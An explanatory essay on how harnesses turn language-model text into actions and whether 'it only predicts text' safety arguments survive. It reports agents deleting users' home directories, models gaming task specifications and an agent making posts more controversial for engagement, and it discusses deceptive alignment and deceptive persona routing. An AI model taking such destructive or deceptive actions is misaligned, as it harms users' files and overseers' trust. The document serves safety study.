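# When a language model's outputs are actions: planning over text, planning over effects, and the safety arguments that depend on the difference

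## How a language model's text becomes an action

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next word or word fragment. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which run on these models, at first mostly produced text that a person could follow or ignore. Developers have since connected the models to software that carries out part of what they write by running commands, editing files or placing orders. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) date the first systems that let a model write and run code on a computer to around 2023 and their widespread use to early 2025. They cite an estimate that annualized spending on AI coding applications had reached $34 billion by September 2026.

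Several arguments for the safety of language models assume that the model only predicts text. Whether these arguments still hold when other software runs the text depends on what the model computes and what happens to its output.

### Predicting the next token

Developers first cut text into tokens, which are words or word fragments from a fixed vocabulary. In next-token training they then run the model over a large body of existing text and score it, at every position, on the probability it gave to the token that actually follows. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (2026) writes the standard loss as

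loss = −Σₜ log pₜ(xₜ₊₁)

where xₜ₊₁ is the actual next token and pₜ is the distribution that the model computed from the tokens up to position t. A token to which the model gave a probability of one half adds 0.69 to the loss, and one to which it gave one in a hundred adds 4.6. An optimization procedure adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that fix what it computes, so as to lower the total. Somebody wrote the training text beforehand, and nothing that the model outputs during this training alters what comes next in it.

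A forward pass is one computation from input tokens to a probability distribution over the next token. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer revises the vector at each position using the vectors at earlier positions. The vector at a given position and layer is called a hidden state. After the last layer, a matrix W converts the hidden state hₜ into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities: pₜ = softmax(W hₜ). To produce text, software draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the input and runs the model again. The weights do not change during use, as Gunsilius and colleagues point out, so a model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next unless someone puts it back into the input.

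Next-token training on a large corpus is usually called pre-training. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) contrasts it with post-training, the methods developers use to turn a next-token predictor into something useful. Some of these methods keep the same loss and change only the text, while others use a quite different training signal.

### One command in a tutorial and in a shell

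On Unix-like systems, the command `rm` removes files but, by default, not directories. In `rm -rf old_site/`, the option `-r` makes it remove the directory and everything inside, according to GNU's *rm* manual page, while `-f` makes it ignore files that do not exist and never ask for confirmation. The page adds that the contents of a removed file can usually be recovered.

Suppose a user asks a model for a tutorial on tidying up a web server, and the model includes the command `rm -rf old_site/` in its answer. The command deletes nothing unless a reader runs it in a terminal.

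Now suppose that a user asks an agent to clear out the old version of a website. An agent is a model together with a harness, the software that runs the model in a loop. The model writes the same tokens, but this time inside a tool call: a string of tokens, usually a function name with arguments, that the harness reads and executes. Anthropic's *How tool use works* and Anthropic's *Bash tool* document the procedure for the Claude models, and one turn of it goes like this:

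1. The harness assembles the context (standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the user's request) and sends it to the model.
2. The model generates tokens one at a time, exactly as before. They form a structured request that names the tool `bash`, a program that runs typed commands, and gives `rm -rf old_site/` as the command.
3. The harness picks the command out of the output and passes it to a running bash process. In Anthropic's sample code a single line does this, by writing the string into the process's input.
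4. Bash runs the command, and the directory disappears. The harness collects whatever bash printed.
5. The harness appends the printed output to the context as more text and runs the model again, which produces either another tool call or a final answer.

The text becomes an action at step 3, and the model has no part in that step. A different harness would have handled the same tokens differently. Anthropic also gives a sample filter that allows nine commands, including `ls` and `cat` but not `rm`. With that filter in place, `rm -rf old_site/` produces an error message and the directory is not deleted. Anthropic describes the filter as a tripwire for obvious mistakes and recommends isolating the whole session in a container or virtual machine. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) argues more generally that a harness update can fundamentally alter an agent's behavior while the model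 stays the same, because the harness determines which tools exist, how much of the history the model receives and when the loop stops.

`rm` prints nothing when it succeeds, and with `-f` it also prints nothing when the directory never existed. The sample code would therefore return the same empty string at step 5 whether the command had deleted ten thousand files or none, and the transcript would contain no record of which had happened.

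The tutorial and the shell are an imperfect comparison because the text before the command differs, so the hidden states differ too. A better comparison keeps the context fixed and changes only what the tool runs. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) trained a language model to predict what a terminal would print after a given command. A harness could send `rm -rf old_site/` to that simulator instead of to bash and return an accurate reply without deleting any files. As long as the replies match, the agent's model receives the same tokens in both cases, and since its weights are the same, so are its hidden states and probabilities.

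Real cases show how much the effects of a model's text can depend on the system that runs it. In December 2025, a software developer's blog reproduced the command with which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted most of a user's Mac: `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/` (Willison, 2025). The last two characters stand for the user's home directory. In a tutorial, they would have been a bad typo that a reader might have caught. In July 2026, the blog quoted Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI on a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files (Willison, 2026). Most commonly, Sottiaux explained, the model had tried to redefine `$HOME`, the variable that holds the home directory's path, to point to a temporary directory, and had then deleted `$HOME` itself by mistake. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*, OpenAI called such deletions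 extremely rare and tied them to sessions with full access and no sandbox. A command that deletes `$HOME` can be harmless or can destroy a user's files, depending on what the variable holds when the command runs.

### Looking ahead in text and planning for effects

Two kinds of foresight could lie behind such a command, and it is easy to take evidence for one as evidence for the other.

Text lookahead is an internal representation of a later token or concept that shapes the tokens written before it. Suppose a model writing a tutorial warns, "The next command will not ask for confirmation," and then gives `rm -rf old_site/`. The warning fits because the command includes `-f`. This is text lookahead if the model's hidden states already represented `-f` while it was writing the warning, and the warning depended on that representation.

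Effect planning means choosing an output because of what executing it should change outside the transcript. For example, an agent plans for effects if it writes `rm -rf old_site/` because running the command will delete the directory and free disk space. But a model might also write the same command only because records of people cleaning up servers tend to continue that way, and the directory would still be deleted. So an agent's success at a task does not by itself show that it plans for effects.

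Engineers can build an explicit comparison of consequences into a system. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) describes a training method in which a model proposes several actions, a second model predicts the next observation after each distinct action, and a critic estimates the value of the resulting state. The second model still predicts an observation, which is blank after a successful `rm -rf`. An ordinary agent has no separate component for comparing consequences. If it weighs them, it does so in its hidden states or in the reasoning text that many current models write before they act.

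Researchers use probes, patching and steering to study a model's hidden states. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a piece of information from those states, such as whether the model is about to write `-f`. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) describes this gap in agents whose hidden states carry information about the value of possible actions. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers can replace a hidden state with one from another run (patching) or add a chosen direction to it (steering), then check whether the output changes.

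The theory of causation also distinguishes conditioning on an event, which means updating on it as evidence, from intervening, which means setting the event oneself. Someone who finds `rm -rf old_site/` in a careful administrator's log has some reason to believe that the directory was disposable, since careful administrators do not delete what they need. Typing the command oneself provides no such evidence, because an intervention, written do(a), gives no information about the event's usual causes. Next-token training on logs teaches a model evidential relations, but an agent with a live shell intervenes, and the correct probabilities can differ between the two cases.

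### Three changes that usually arrive together

People who contrast agents with "mere" text predictors tend to conflate three changes: software executes the model's output, the results return to the model's context within a task, and developers train the weights on outcomes. Commercial coding agents typically combine all three, but each can occur without the others.

A ten-line script could execute a model's output without a loop or special training, by passing it to bash once and discarding what bash returns. If the output were a command to delete a directory, bash would delete it, but the forward passes that produced the command would be the same as without the script.

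When results are returned to a language model, its later inputs depend on its earlier outputs, even though its weights stay fixed. In *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) write the context as a list [x, o₀, …, oₖ], where x is the original input and each o is an output of the computing device. At every step, a policy maps the current list either to a halt or to a request ⟨q, i⟩, which means "run program q on input i", and the device's output is added to the list. They note that a single forward pass is a bounded computation, while a fixed model with an external memory can in principle compute anything that a computer can. They use this coupling to prove that no algorithm can predict, for every agent and input, whether the agent will run a program equivalent to a given dangerous one. The proof establishes that the coupled system can have properties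 that the model alone lacks, but it relies on policies constructed for the purpose, so it does not show how likely a particular commercial model is to take a harmful action such as deleting a home directory.

Outcome training is reinforcement learning that rewards a model for the results of its outputs, and it changes the model's weights. OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) reports that the company trained codex-1, the model behind an early coding agent, by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks, partly so that it would keep running tests until they passed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) warns that a simple instruction such as "clean the folder" can mask `rm -rf`, and reports that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered a user's own edits. OpenAI therefore added a simulated user who made conflicting edits during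 reinforcement learning, and rewarded the model when it did not revert them. After such training, the same context can lead to different hidden states and a different command, a change that executing commands alone cannot cause.

The opposite case is consequence-invariant training, in which no signal depends on the effects of deploying the model's outputs. The clearest example is next-token training on text that people wrote before the model existed. Other training is harder to classify. Anthropic says it optimized Claude on thousands of successful trajectories that use its own tool formats. Even if it had used plain next-token training, consequences would have affected the training because the trajectories were chosen for their success. Outcome training can also use predicted results instead of real ones. The Qwen Team used its simulator in place of about four thousand environments for the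 reinforcement learning of agents, so the rewards depended on what the simulator predicted.

A system can also have some of these changes without the others. If a model fresh from pre-training is connected to a live shell, it has execution and returning results but no outcome training. A model that was rewarded for correct answers in mathematics and now only chats has outcome training but no execution. Most of the disagreement about "it only predicts text" is over which of the changes matter, and for what. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines the harness as what transforms a "stateless text-completion engine" into a "goal-directed agent". This definition attributes the goals to the harness, which is already a position in that disagreement.

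Some hold that a model connected to a shell is still a predictor, because the shell changes what happens to the text but not what the model computes. On this view, the safety arguments about prediction largely still apply. Others hold that executing the model's outputs makes it part of what it predicts, because later text then depends on those outputs and there is no longer an independent future for its predictions to be right or wrong about. A third view is that only training on consequences changes the safety arguments, because rewards for outcomes can give a model a tendency to select outputs for their effects, while neither a shell nor a returned result does.

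## The view that a predictor stays a predictor when its output is executed

If a model trained only to predict text deletes a directory through a live shell, people who hold this view attribute the deletion to the harness, which runs the model's output as commands. They judge whether the model itself is dangerous by what next-token training produced, which they believe is a system with no goals of its own.

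### A simulator and its characters

In the 2010s, writers on AI safety mostly discussed systems built for a purpose. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, they compared three designs: an agent, which pursues a goal without further instruction; a genie, which carries out an order and waits for the next; and an oracle, which answers questions. In *Simulators* (September 2022), janus, a pseudonymous researcher then at the AI company Conjecture, argued that a model trained to predict the next token is none of these, although the right prompt can make it behave like any of them.

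janus called such a model a simulator, and called the people and things that appear in its output simulacra. The analogy is with physics. When a student fails an exam, nobody concludes that the laws of physics have not mastered the course, even though those laws govern everything the student does. Likewise, a plan in a model's output belongs to the character who makes it, and the network is only the rule that produces the next word. The same rule would continue the story of a character with the opposite plan, or end the scene.

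The loss explains why training might produce such a thing. Suppose that in 70% of the logs matching some context the administrator deletes the old directory, and in the other 30% archives it. A model that gives deletion the probability p has an average loss of

−0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p)

which is lowest at p = 0.7, where it equals 0.61. A model that put 99% on deletion would average 1.39, even if deletion were the better choice every time. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper, because reporting the true frequencies gives the best expected score. An agent trying to manage the server well would simply pick the better option.

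From considerations like these, janus concluded that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any goals and any degree of skill, up to the limit of the model's own power. This is called the prediction orthogonality thesis. It combines an older claim, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, with the assumption that a predictor can in principle model agents. As janus pointed out, the thesis also depends on training having produced a model whose objective is prediction.

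The essay also does not call such a model harmless. janus thought it would be undignified to gloss over the arrival of capable artificial agents on the grounds that the network behind them "only cares about predicting the next word", and expected models to do good or harm mainly through their simulacra.

Some critics objected to calling language models "simulators". Text on the internet includes hashes, which are scrambled codes computed from an input, followed by the input itself. Whoever wrote such a pair had the input first, so a model that retraced the writing process in the order of the text could not recover the input from the hash. Defenders replied that the simulation is the sampling of text, in which the text so far is the state and the network supplies the rule for the next state. The view that a predictor stays a predictor when its output is executed depends only on this narrower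 claim.

### Predicting what a camera would record

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) ask how people could safely use a powerful model if it really was a predictor. They treat the procedure that collected the training text as a camera pointed at the world. The model infers which states of the world would most likely have produced the text so far, then predicts what the camera would record next. A prompt is evidence about the past as well as the future. For example, if someone digs up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, it was probably there yesterday. But a prompt can supply only observations, so a user can condition the model on a web page that reports a cure but not on the cure actually existing.

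Hubinger and colleagues are optimistic mainly because prediction is a simple goal. Any model that predicts well must already contain a detailed model of the world, so they argue that "output the likeliest next observation" takes little extra information to specify, whereas "satisfy human preferences" takes a great deal. This matters for deceptive alignment, in which a model with some other goal performs well in training only to get through it. When the intended goal is complicated, a simple wrong goal can be the more compact solution, because the model can infer what its trainers want as it goes along. A prediction goal largely removes that advantage, though it must still specify which camera's observations to predict. The researchers therefore call prediction the easiest inner alignment problem they know of, where inner alignment means getting a model to have the goal its developers intended.

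They accept chains of reasoning, where the model's earlier output becomes part of its context, as long as the reasoner it is predicting is trustworthy. They rule out turning the model into an agent, and recommend using it to predict people doing research. They did not propose connecting a predictor to a shell, so extending their analysis to a live shell requires the further premise that execution changes only the harness.

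Commercial models have also gone through post-training, and the view covers them only if they are still predictors afterwards. Hubinger and colleagues discuss this as the RLHF conditioning hypothesis, after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards outputs that people prefer. According to the hypothesis, such training yields the original predictor conditioned on some piece of evidence, for instance that the following text is helpful. In an ideal case the mathematics bears this out. If training maximizes the average reward r minus β times the distance between the new and old distributions (their KL divergence), the best new distribution is

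p_new(x) ∝ p_old(x) · exp(r(x)/β)

This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the old distribution as the prior and the exponential as the likelihood. If two replies have original probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and rewards of 0 and 1, the second reply's probability rises to 0.23 when β = 1 and to above 0.999 when β = 0.1. Hubinger and colleagues consider the hypothesis plausible but uncertain. Real training may not reach this ideal, and it might instead repurpose the machinery that predicts goal-directed people to choose the model's own outputs.

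### Five arguments

People who say that a model "only predicts text" may have any of five arguments in mind.

| Argument | Premise | Step it licenses | What the premise concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-in-between | Text changes nothing until a person decides to act on it | Checking the text before acting on it is enough to prevent harm | Execution |
| Short-horizon | Next-token training scores each prediction only on the token that actually follows | The model has no reason to steer what comes later | Training |
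| No-stake | Training never scores the consequences of the model's outputs | The model is indifferent to which outcome its prediction describes or brings about | Training |
| Character | The model learns to continue text by people with many incompatible goals | A goal that appears in the output belongs to a simulated character, not to the model | Training |
| Transcript | Post-training gives the model one stable character | What the model says in conversation shows what it would do | Training |

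Only the human-in-between argument has a premise about execution, so people who hold this view expect the other four arguments to still apply when a model is connected to a shell.

The human-in-between argument comes from the older debate about tools and oracles. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, contrasted an agent, which works out the best action and takes it, with a tool, which works out the best action and shows it to a person. Google Maps suggests a route but does not drive the car. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern describes the related safety proposal of confining AI to tasks such as classification and prediction and having humans approve and execute every action. Gwern expected agents to outcompete tools anyway, because they would be more intelligent and worth more money. *Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool asked for the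 best plan might recommend using itself as an agent, since it may be the most effective resource its owner has. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a more recent page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs tend to behave more like agents as developers train them to be more effective.

People also disagreed about whether merely reading an answer is safe. *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"* describes an imaginary system that has to get rid of a patient's disease. It predicts a painful death in such frightening terms that the patient commits suicide, which eliminates the disease. One participant replies that this system is still designed as an agent because it chose its words for their effect on the reader, and that a tool would keep the search for an answer separate from the choice of how to present it. This participant therefore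 did not think that having a person approve every action was enough to make a system a tool.

The short-horizon argument is that a model gains nothing by making a worse prediction now in the hope of easier ones later, because the training text is fixed. Hubinger and colleagues build this into their idea of a predictor. They write that it would never turn the world into a supercomputer to improve its predictions unless it was predicting an agent that would. The argument applies only to outputs. As janus acknowledged in a footnote, training can still shape the hidden states at one position to help with later tokens, so a model could have text lookahead without contradicting the argument.

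The no-stake argument is about preferences over outcomes. An agent that valued accurate prediction would have reasons to make the world more predictable, to improve itself and to avoid being shut down. janus saw no reason to expect such preferences from next-token training, which never samples the model's output and scores what happens next. A next-token predictor therefore cannot avoid hard cases in training by producing something easier, as a generative adversarial network can. In such a network, one part generates images, a second is trained to tell them from real ones, and training scores the first on the images it generates. janus describes one, trained on anime drawings, that always hid the characters' hands because hands are hard to draw convincingly.

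Suppose an agent writes, "I have to get this server clean before the audit," and then deletes a directory. According to the character argument, the determination belongs to a simulated administrator. Given a different context, the same weights would continue the log of a colleague trying to save the directory. On this view, the sentence is no evidence that the network has a goal of cleaning servers, and a user can replace the administrator by changing the context.

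The transcript argument also has to assume that post-training has produced a single character who appears in both conversation and action. If the context determines the character, a careful answer in a chat is evidence about the character in that chat, and a shell session might bring out a different one. janus warned against drawing general conclusions about a model from its behavior under one prompt. If the assumption holds, a model's explanation of why it would never delete files without asking is evidence about its next tool call.

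### Risks that the authors conceded

Much of *Conditioning Predictive Models* discusses how a perfect predictor could still be dangerous. The risk that Hubinger and colleagues discuss at greatest length is that it might predict the output of other AI systems. They had a version of GPT-3.5 continue an article called "The future of AI", and it finished with the line "This article was written by an AI writer." Predicting that a text was written by an AI becomes more reasonable as AI improves. An exceptionally strong chess game in 1990 would have been played by exceptional humans, but by 2022 it was almost certainly played by a machine. Similarly, a user who asks for research far beyond what people could produce may get the model's best guess at what an AI, possibly a hostile one, would write.

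To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the model assigns a probability of one in a thousand that a hostile superintelligence already exists and would fake whatever the prompt describes. If none exists, the model assigns a probability of one in ten thousand that people would produce it unaided. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a hostile source given the prompt is then about 91%, and it rises as people become less likely to have written the requested text. The predictor doesn't have to be superintelligent itself. Hubinger and colleagues point out that it would be unwise to trust even a human who was trying their best to imitate a hostile superintelligence.

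The same concern applies to ordinary chatbots. Asking a model to continue the text after an "AI:" label amounts to asking it to predict an AI. They call this highly unsafe because the predicted system may not be safe. A coding agent raises the same problem, because its context usually identifies it as an AI and fills up with its earlier tool calls.

A prediction can also bring about what it predicts. In their example, a model forecasts a fall in the stock market, its readers sell, and the market falls. Training on past text gives a model no incentive either to take such effects into account or to ignore them, since its predictions never influenced that text. A model that did take them into account might favor forecasts that make the world more predictable, even if it was optimizing only its current forecast. The argument that a predictor has a short horizon could then hold even though the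 argument that it has no stake in what happens failed.

Hubinger and colleagues also raise two stranger possibilities. A model might infer that its training data came from a simulation. Its predictions would then depend on what it expected the people or AIs running the simulation to do next. A predictor that searched internally for useful programs might also find and run a harmful one, because nothing in the goal of prediction counts against doing so.

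### From simulators to personas

In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), the Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah restate the view for current assistants. They claim no originality and cite janus and Hubinger and colleagues. They propose that a model learns to simulate many personas during pre-training, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the product behaves.

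This account explains some otherwise odd results. Models that researchers trained to write insecure code in response to simple coding tasks also began to express a desire to harm people. A person who slips vulnerabilities into someone's code is more likely to be malicious, so on this account the training changed how the model represents the Assistant. The broader change did not appear when the prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. Other researchers found a feature in GPT-4o's hidden states that was active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training text, and steering with it strengthened or weakened the bad behavior.

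The transcript argument requires a stable Assistant. Marks and colleagues argue that understanding the Assistant's psychology helps predict what it will do in untested situations, but they are unsure how much of a system's behavior the Assistant's psychology explains, and they describe a range of views. On the operating system view, the network is neutral, and all goal-directed behavior comes from the personas it runs. At the other extreme, the network is a "shoggoth", an alien creature with its own goals that wears the Assistant as a mask.

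The router view is an intermediate position on which post-training adds a simple mechanism for choosing personas. Suppose developers train a model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. Whenever the Olympics came up, the model could switch from a well-informed persona to one whose knowledge stops in 2020. The system would deceive its users even though neither persona lied, and someone who studied each persona separately would miss the deception.

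One of their experiments counts against the strictest version of the view, that a post-trained model is still purely a predictor. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user promises it one of two tasks, depending on a coin toss. Heads meant a dice problem, a kind of task the model prefers, and tails meant planning to poison a city's water supply. They had the model continue the user's message from the point where the coin lands. A pure predictor should write "heads" and "tails" about equally often, but the model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 combinations of tasks and coin sides, the model favored the side linked to the task it preferred, while the pre-trained version typically stayed near 50%.

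This matters for the no-stake argument because the model favored one outcome in text that the Assistant was not supposed to be writing. Marks and colleagues say the operating system view can explain this as the Assistant's traits leaking into other text, while on the shoggoth view the network itself has acquired the preferences. Other observations look more like plain prediction. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as part of a programming notebook file instead of writing a poem.

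They expect that much more post-training would give models more opportunity to develop goal-directed behavior that doesn't come from any persona. Reinforcement learning can produce such behavior from scratch, as it did in networks that learned superhuman chess and Go without seeing a human game. Post-training grew substantially during 2025, and they judge that the persona model did not become a worse guide to assistants in that time, but they think it could become much less useful in the future.

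## The view that execution makes the predictor part of what it predicts

An agent's transcript depends partly on what the model wrote earlier, whereas the text used in next-token training is fixed. For example, the next directory listing will lack `old_site/` if the agent deletes it, or include an archive if the agent archives it instead. Some researchers think this dependence could turn a passive predictor into a system that pushes the world toward its predictions.

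### Two ways to remove a prediction error

The argument borrows from active inference, a theory of the brain that the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others developed. In this theory, a brain constantly predicts its sensory input and uses the errors to correct its model of the world. It can also remove an error by acting to make the prediction true. In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, a 2024 episode of the podcast AXRP, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit gives the example of someone who expects to be holding a cup of tea in a few seconds but whose hand is empty. That person can remove the error by giving up the expectation or by picking up the cup.

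In a simplified form, let m be the predicted reading of a sense and o(a) the reading that follows action a. The error is

(o(a) − m)²

Perception reduces it by moving m toward the reading, and action does so by changing the reading to match m. The theory represents goals as predictions. According to *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024), an active inference agent assumes that its goals were achieved and infers which actions would most probably have led there.

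A system that only reduced its prediction errors would have no reason to predict tea. Kulveit said that by default it would try to make its environment more predictable. Animals are also supposed to have "fixed priors", predictions that evolution has made impossible to revise. If a brain always predicts a body temperature of 37 °C, it cannot get used to 36 °C and can remove the error only by acting. Kulveit considered it fairly uncontroversial among neuroscientists that brains predict their inputs, but more controversial that the same machinery guides action.

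### How outputs could return to the model

In *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, Kulveit and Hadshar (2023) applied the theory to language models. They thought a simulator differed little from the predictive model that the theory attributes to the brain, except that a simulator supposedly does not act. They argued that GPT models did act on the world of text, because people published what the models wrote, carried out their plans and connected them to other software. The models mostly could not perceive the effects, since developers trained new models only occasionally and on old data. They expected simulators to tend to become active inference systems once they could readily perceive these effects.

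They thought continuous learning, fine-tuning, live internet access and greater similarity between successive models could all help close the loop. Later that year, Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, described web search and reinforcement learning as minimal versions of the loop, because what a model did after release still had no effect on its training. They expected three tighter versions to follow, listed in the last three rows of this table.

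| Path from the outputs back to the model | Does it change the weights? | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Search results and tool results enter the context | No | Routine in agents |
| The model acts in a training environment that rewards it | Yes, before release | In use, for example in training codex-1 |
| A new model trains on published text that older models wrote | Yes, between generations | Happens unless developers filter that text out |
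| Developers fine-tune later versions on users' conversations | Yes, between versions | Happens for some products |
| The model updates continuously on its outputs and users' responses | Yes, during use | Not in standard commercial agents, whose weights stay fixed |

Kulveit and Hadshar expected models to become more aware of themselves, and to pull the world toward their beliefs, as the loop became faster and carried more information. They called these expectations speculative. Suppose a model finds a very good way to explain a formula. Many users learn the explanation, and it spreads into papers and blogs. If the next model has or discovers the same computation, training will reinforce it, because it now predicts that text well. Kulveit and Hadshar added that none of this requires the model to want anything.

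janus largely agreed in a comment on the post. A model trained while its outputs affected its data could learn how its own activity relates to what it observes later, and could then reduce its error by changing the world. A model trained on fixed text would be "consequence-blind". janus was less sure what would give such a system its goals. With no fixed priors, it would presumably make the world more predictable, in a direction quite unlike anything animals or humans aim for. janus suggested first giving the model an optimism bias, a belief that everything will turn out well by human standards, and then closing the loop. But doing that, janus conceded, would still require solving the full alignment problem.

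### Forecasts that make themselves accurate

Statisticians and economists knew about this kind of feedback long before language models. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls predictions "performative" when they influence what they predict. In its example, a bank decides that a loan applicant is likely to default and charges a high interest rate, which makes the default more likely.

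Suppose, with invented numbers, that the bank charges its normal rate when the forecast probability of default is below 0.5, and 10% of borrowers then default. At 0.5 or above it charges a much higher rate, and 90% default. Forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 are both accurate, with the same average log loss of 0.33, so the bank's initial forecast determines which one it reaches. If it starts at 0.4, it sees 10% of its borrowers default and retrains its model to forecast 0.1. If it starts at 0.6 with the same borrowers, it sees 90% default and retrains to 0.9, and its records then match the forecast.

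Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, meaning it is the best model for the data that result from using it. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) explains that these data can never show that another model would have been better. Some situations have no stable forecast. If low forecasts led to a 90% default rate and high forecasts led to a 10% rate, retraining would alternate between forecasts of 10% and 90% forever.

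A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss once its influence on the data is counted, but it may be inaccurate. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin. In one version, forecasting a probability of heads of 0.5 + θ makes the actual probability 0.7 + 0.2θ. The stable forecast, 0.75, matches the actual probability and has an expected squared error of 0.1875. A forecast of 0.83 has a lower expected squared error, 0.1833, even though the coin then lands heads only 77% of the time. The higher forecast makes the coin more predictable, which reduces the error by more than the inaccuracy adds.

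The usual proof that a proper scoring rule rewards honest forecasts therefore fails here, because it assumes that the forecast cannot affect the event. Most work on scoring rules makes the same assumption, according to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025). *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies what happens without it. The results cover the logarithmic score, which is the negative of the loss in next-token training. The paper proves that under fairly mild conditions, and excluding forecasts that give some outcome a probability of zero or one, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never accurate. In its simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10% were common. In contrast, repeated retraining led to forecasts that were accurate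 or nearly so.

Retraining can still favor some accurate forecasts over others. Oesterheld and colleagues give an example in which a newspaper's forecast of a bank run would be accurate at 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9. Under their formula, a forecast of 0.55 makes the probability of a run about 0.54. If the newspaper kept replacing its forecast with the resulting probability, the forecast would fall to 0.1, even though nobody had aimed to make a run less likely.

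A forecaster that took its own influence into account would have a reason to prefer one accurate forecast over another. Suppose the lending bank's two possible default rates were 30% and 99%. Both forecasts would be accurate, but the average log loss would be 0.61 for a forecast of 0.3 and only 0.06 for a forecast of 0.99. The forecaster would therefore score better by predicting, and so causing, an almost certain default. Scientist AI, a proposed design for a predictor without goals, faces the same problem.

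### What would make a model prefer predictable results

Kulveit and Hadshar's argument therefore also requires the model to choose outputs for their influence on later text. Prediction error cannot cause an agent with frozen weights to do this. When bash returns output that the model gave a low probability, no training procedure computes a loss, and the model is no more likely to choose a predictable command next time.

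Pre-training on human text does not create the preference either because, as janus explained in *Simulators*, it never scores what follows from the model's own output. Caspar Oesterheld illustrated this with a toy model in a comment on *How LLMs are and are not myopic* (2023). The same example can be adapted to server logs in which an empty line always follows a deletion command, while a long, unpredictable list of files follows an archiving command. A model that always predicted deletion would do worse on the command and predict the next line no better, because in training that line follows the command the administrator actually typed.

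This reasoning holds only partly when the training text includes earlier models' outputs. But training still treats that text as fixed while it adjusts the weights. In the formula example, training reinforces the computation because it predicts copies of its own explanation, and never compares the futures that different explanations would have produced. This resembles the spread of a catchy phrase more than effect planning. It could make the world more like what models already tend to write, without giving any model a preference for a predictable world.

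Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested when small learning systems would influence their prediction targets to make them easier to predict. One system had to predict two random numbers, both zero on average, so the best guess for each was zero. But if it guessed above 0.5 for one of them, the other would stop varying at the next step, making it easy to predict. Under ordinary gradient training, the system almost never exploited this. The researchers then trained many copies at once and regularly replaced the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. In large populations, the systems often sacrificed accuracy now for easier predictions later, although the loss function had not changed.

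Another of their experiments shows that the preference can appear by accident. A learner played a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, so cooperating lowered its current reward but raised its next one. When trained with one standard reinforcement learning method, set to count only the current reward, the learner still cooperated 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs. Consecutive moves were usually the same, so cooperation tended to coincide with a high reward, and the method wrongly attributed the reward to cooperation.

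Neither experiment used a language model. *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test* (2023) proposed fine-tuning one on the prisoner's dilemma, rewarding only the current move, to see whether it would cooperate with its future self. A positive result might be hard to interpret, because the model could be imitating the far-sighted people in its training text.

Learning in context is another possible route, since a model can adapt to the results of its earlier outputs while its weights stay fixed. Pan, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, found that models that acted on the world and then saw the results could pursue an objective in ways that caused harmful side effects. For example, an agent told to increase engagement on Twitter might reread its earlier posts and make the next ones more controversial.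 *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024) reports that GPT-4o, o1-preview and their smaller versions could learn to game a task's specification by reflecting on repeated attempts, with no further training. But these models had been post-trained to be helpful and were pursuing a task or a reward, and neither paper shows a model seeking inputs that are easier to predict.

One reader of Kulveit and Hadshar's post objected that the loop is already closed in any chat, because the model reads from and writes to the same context, and the user is the environment. If someone inserts improbable words, the model steers the text back toward likelier text, much as an animal restores its temperature. This is a loop that needs no weight updates, but ordinary sampling does not minimize surprise. A model that copies administrators by deleting the directory 70% of the time and archiving it otherwise has an average log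 loss of 0.61 on its own choices, and always deleting would lower that to 0.36.

A model can therefore be part of what it predicts without weight updates or in-context learning. But it would come to favor predictable futures only if something selected for that preference or produced it by accident, and so far the experimental evidence of this preference comes from small systems whose weights were changing.

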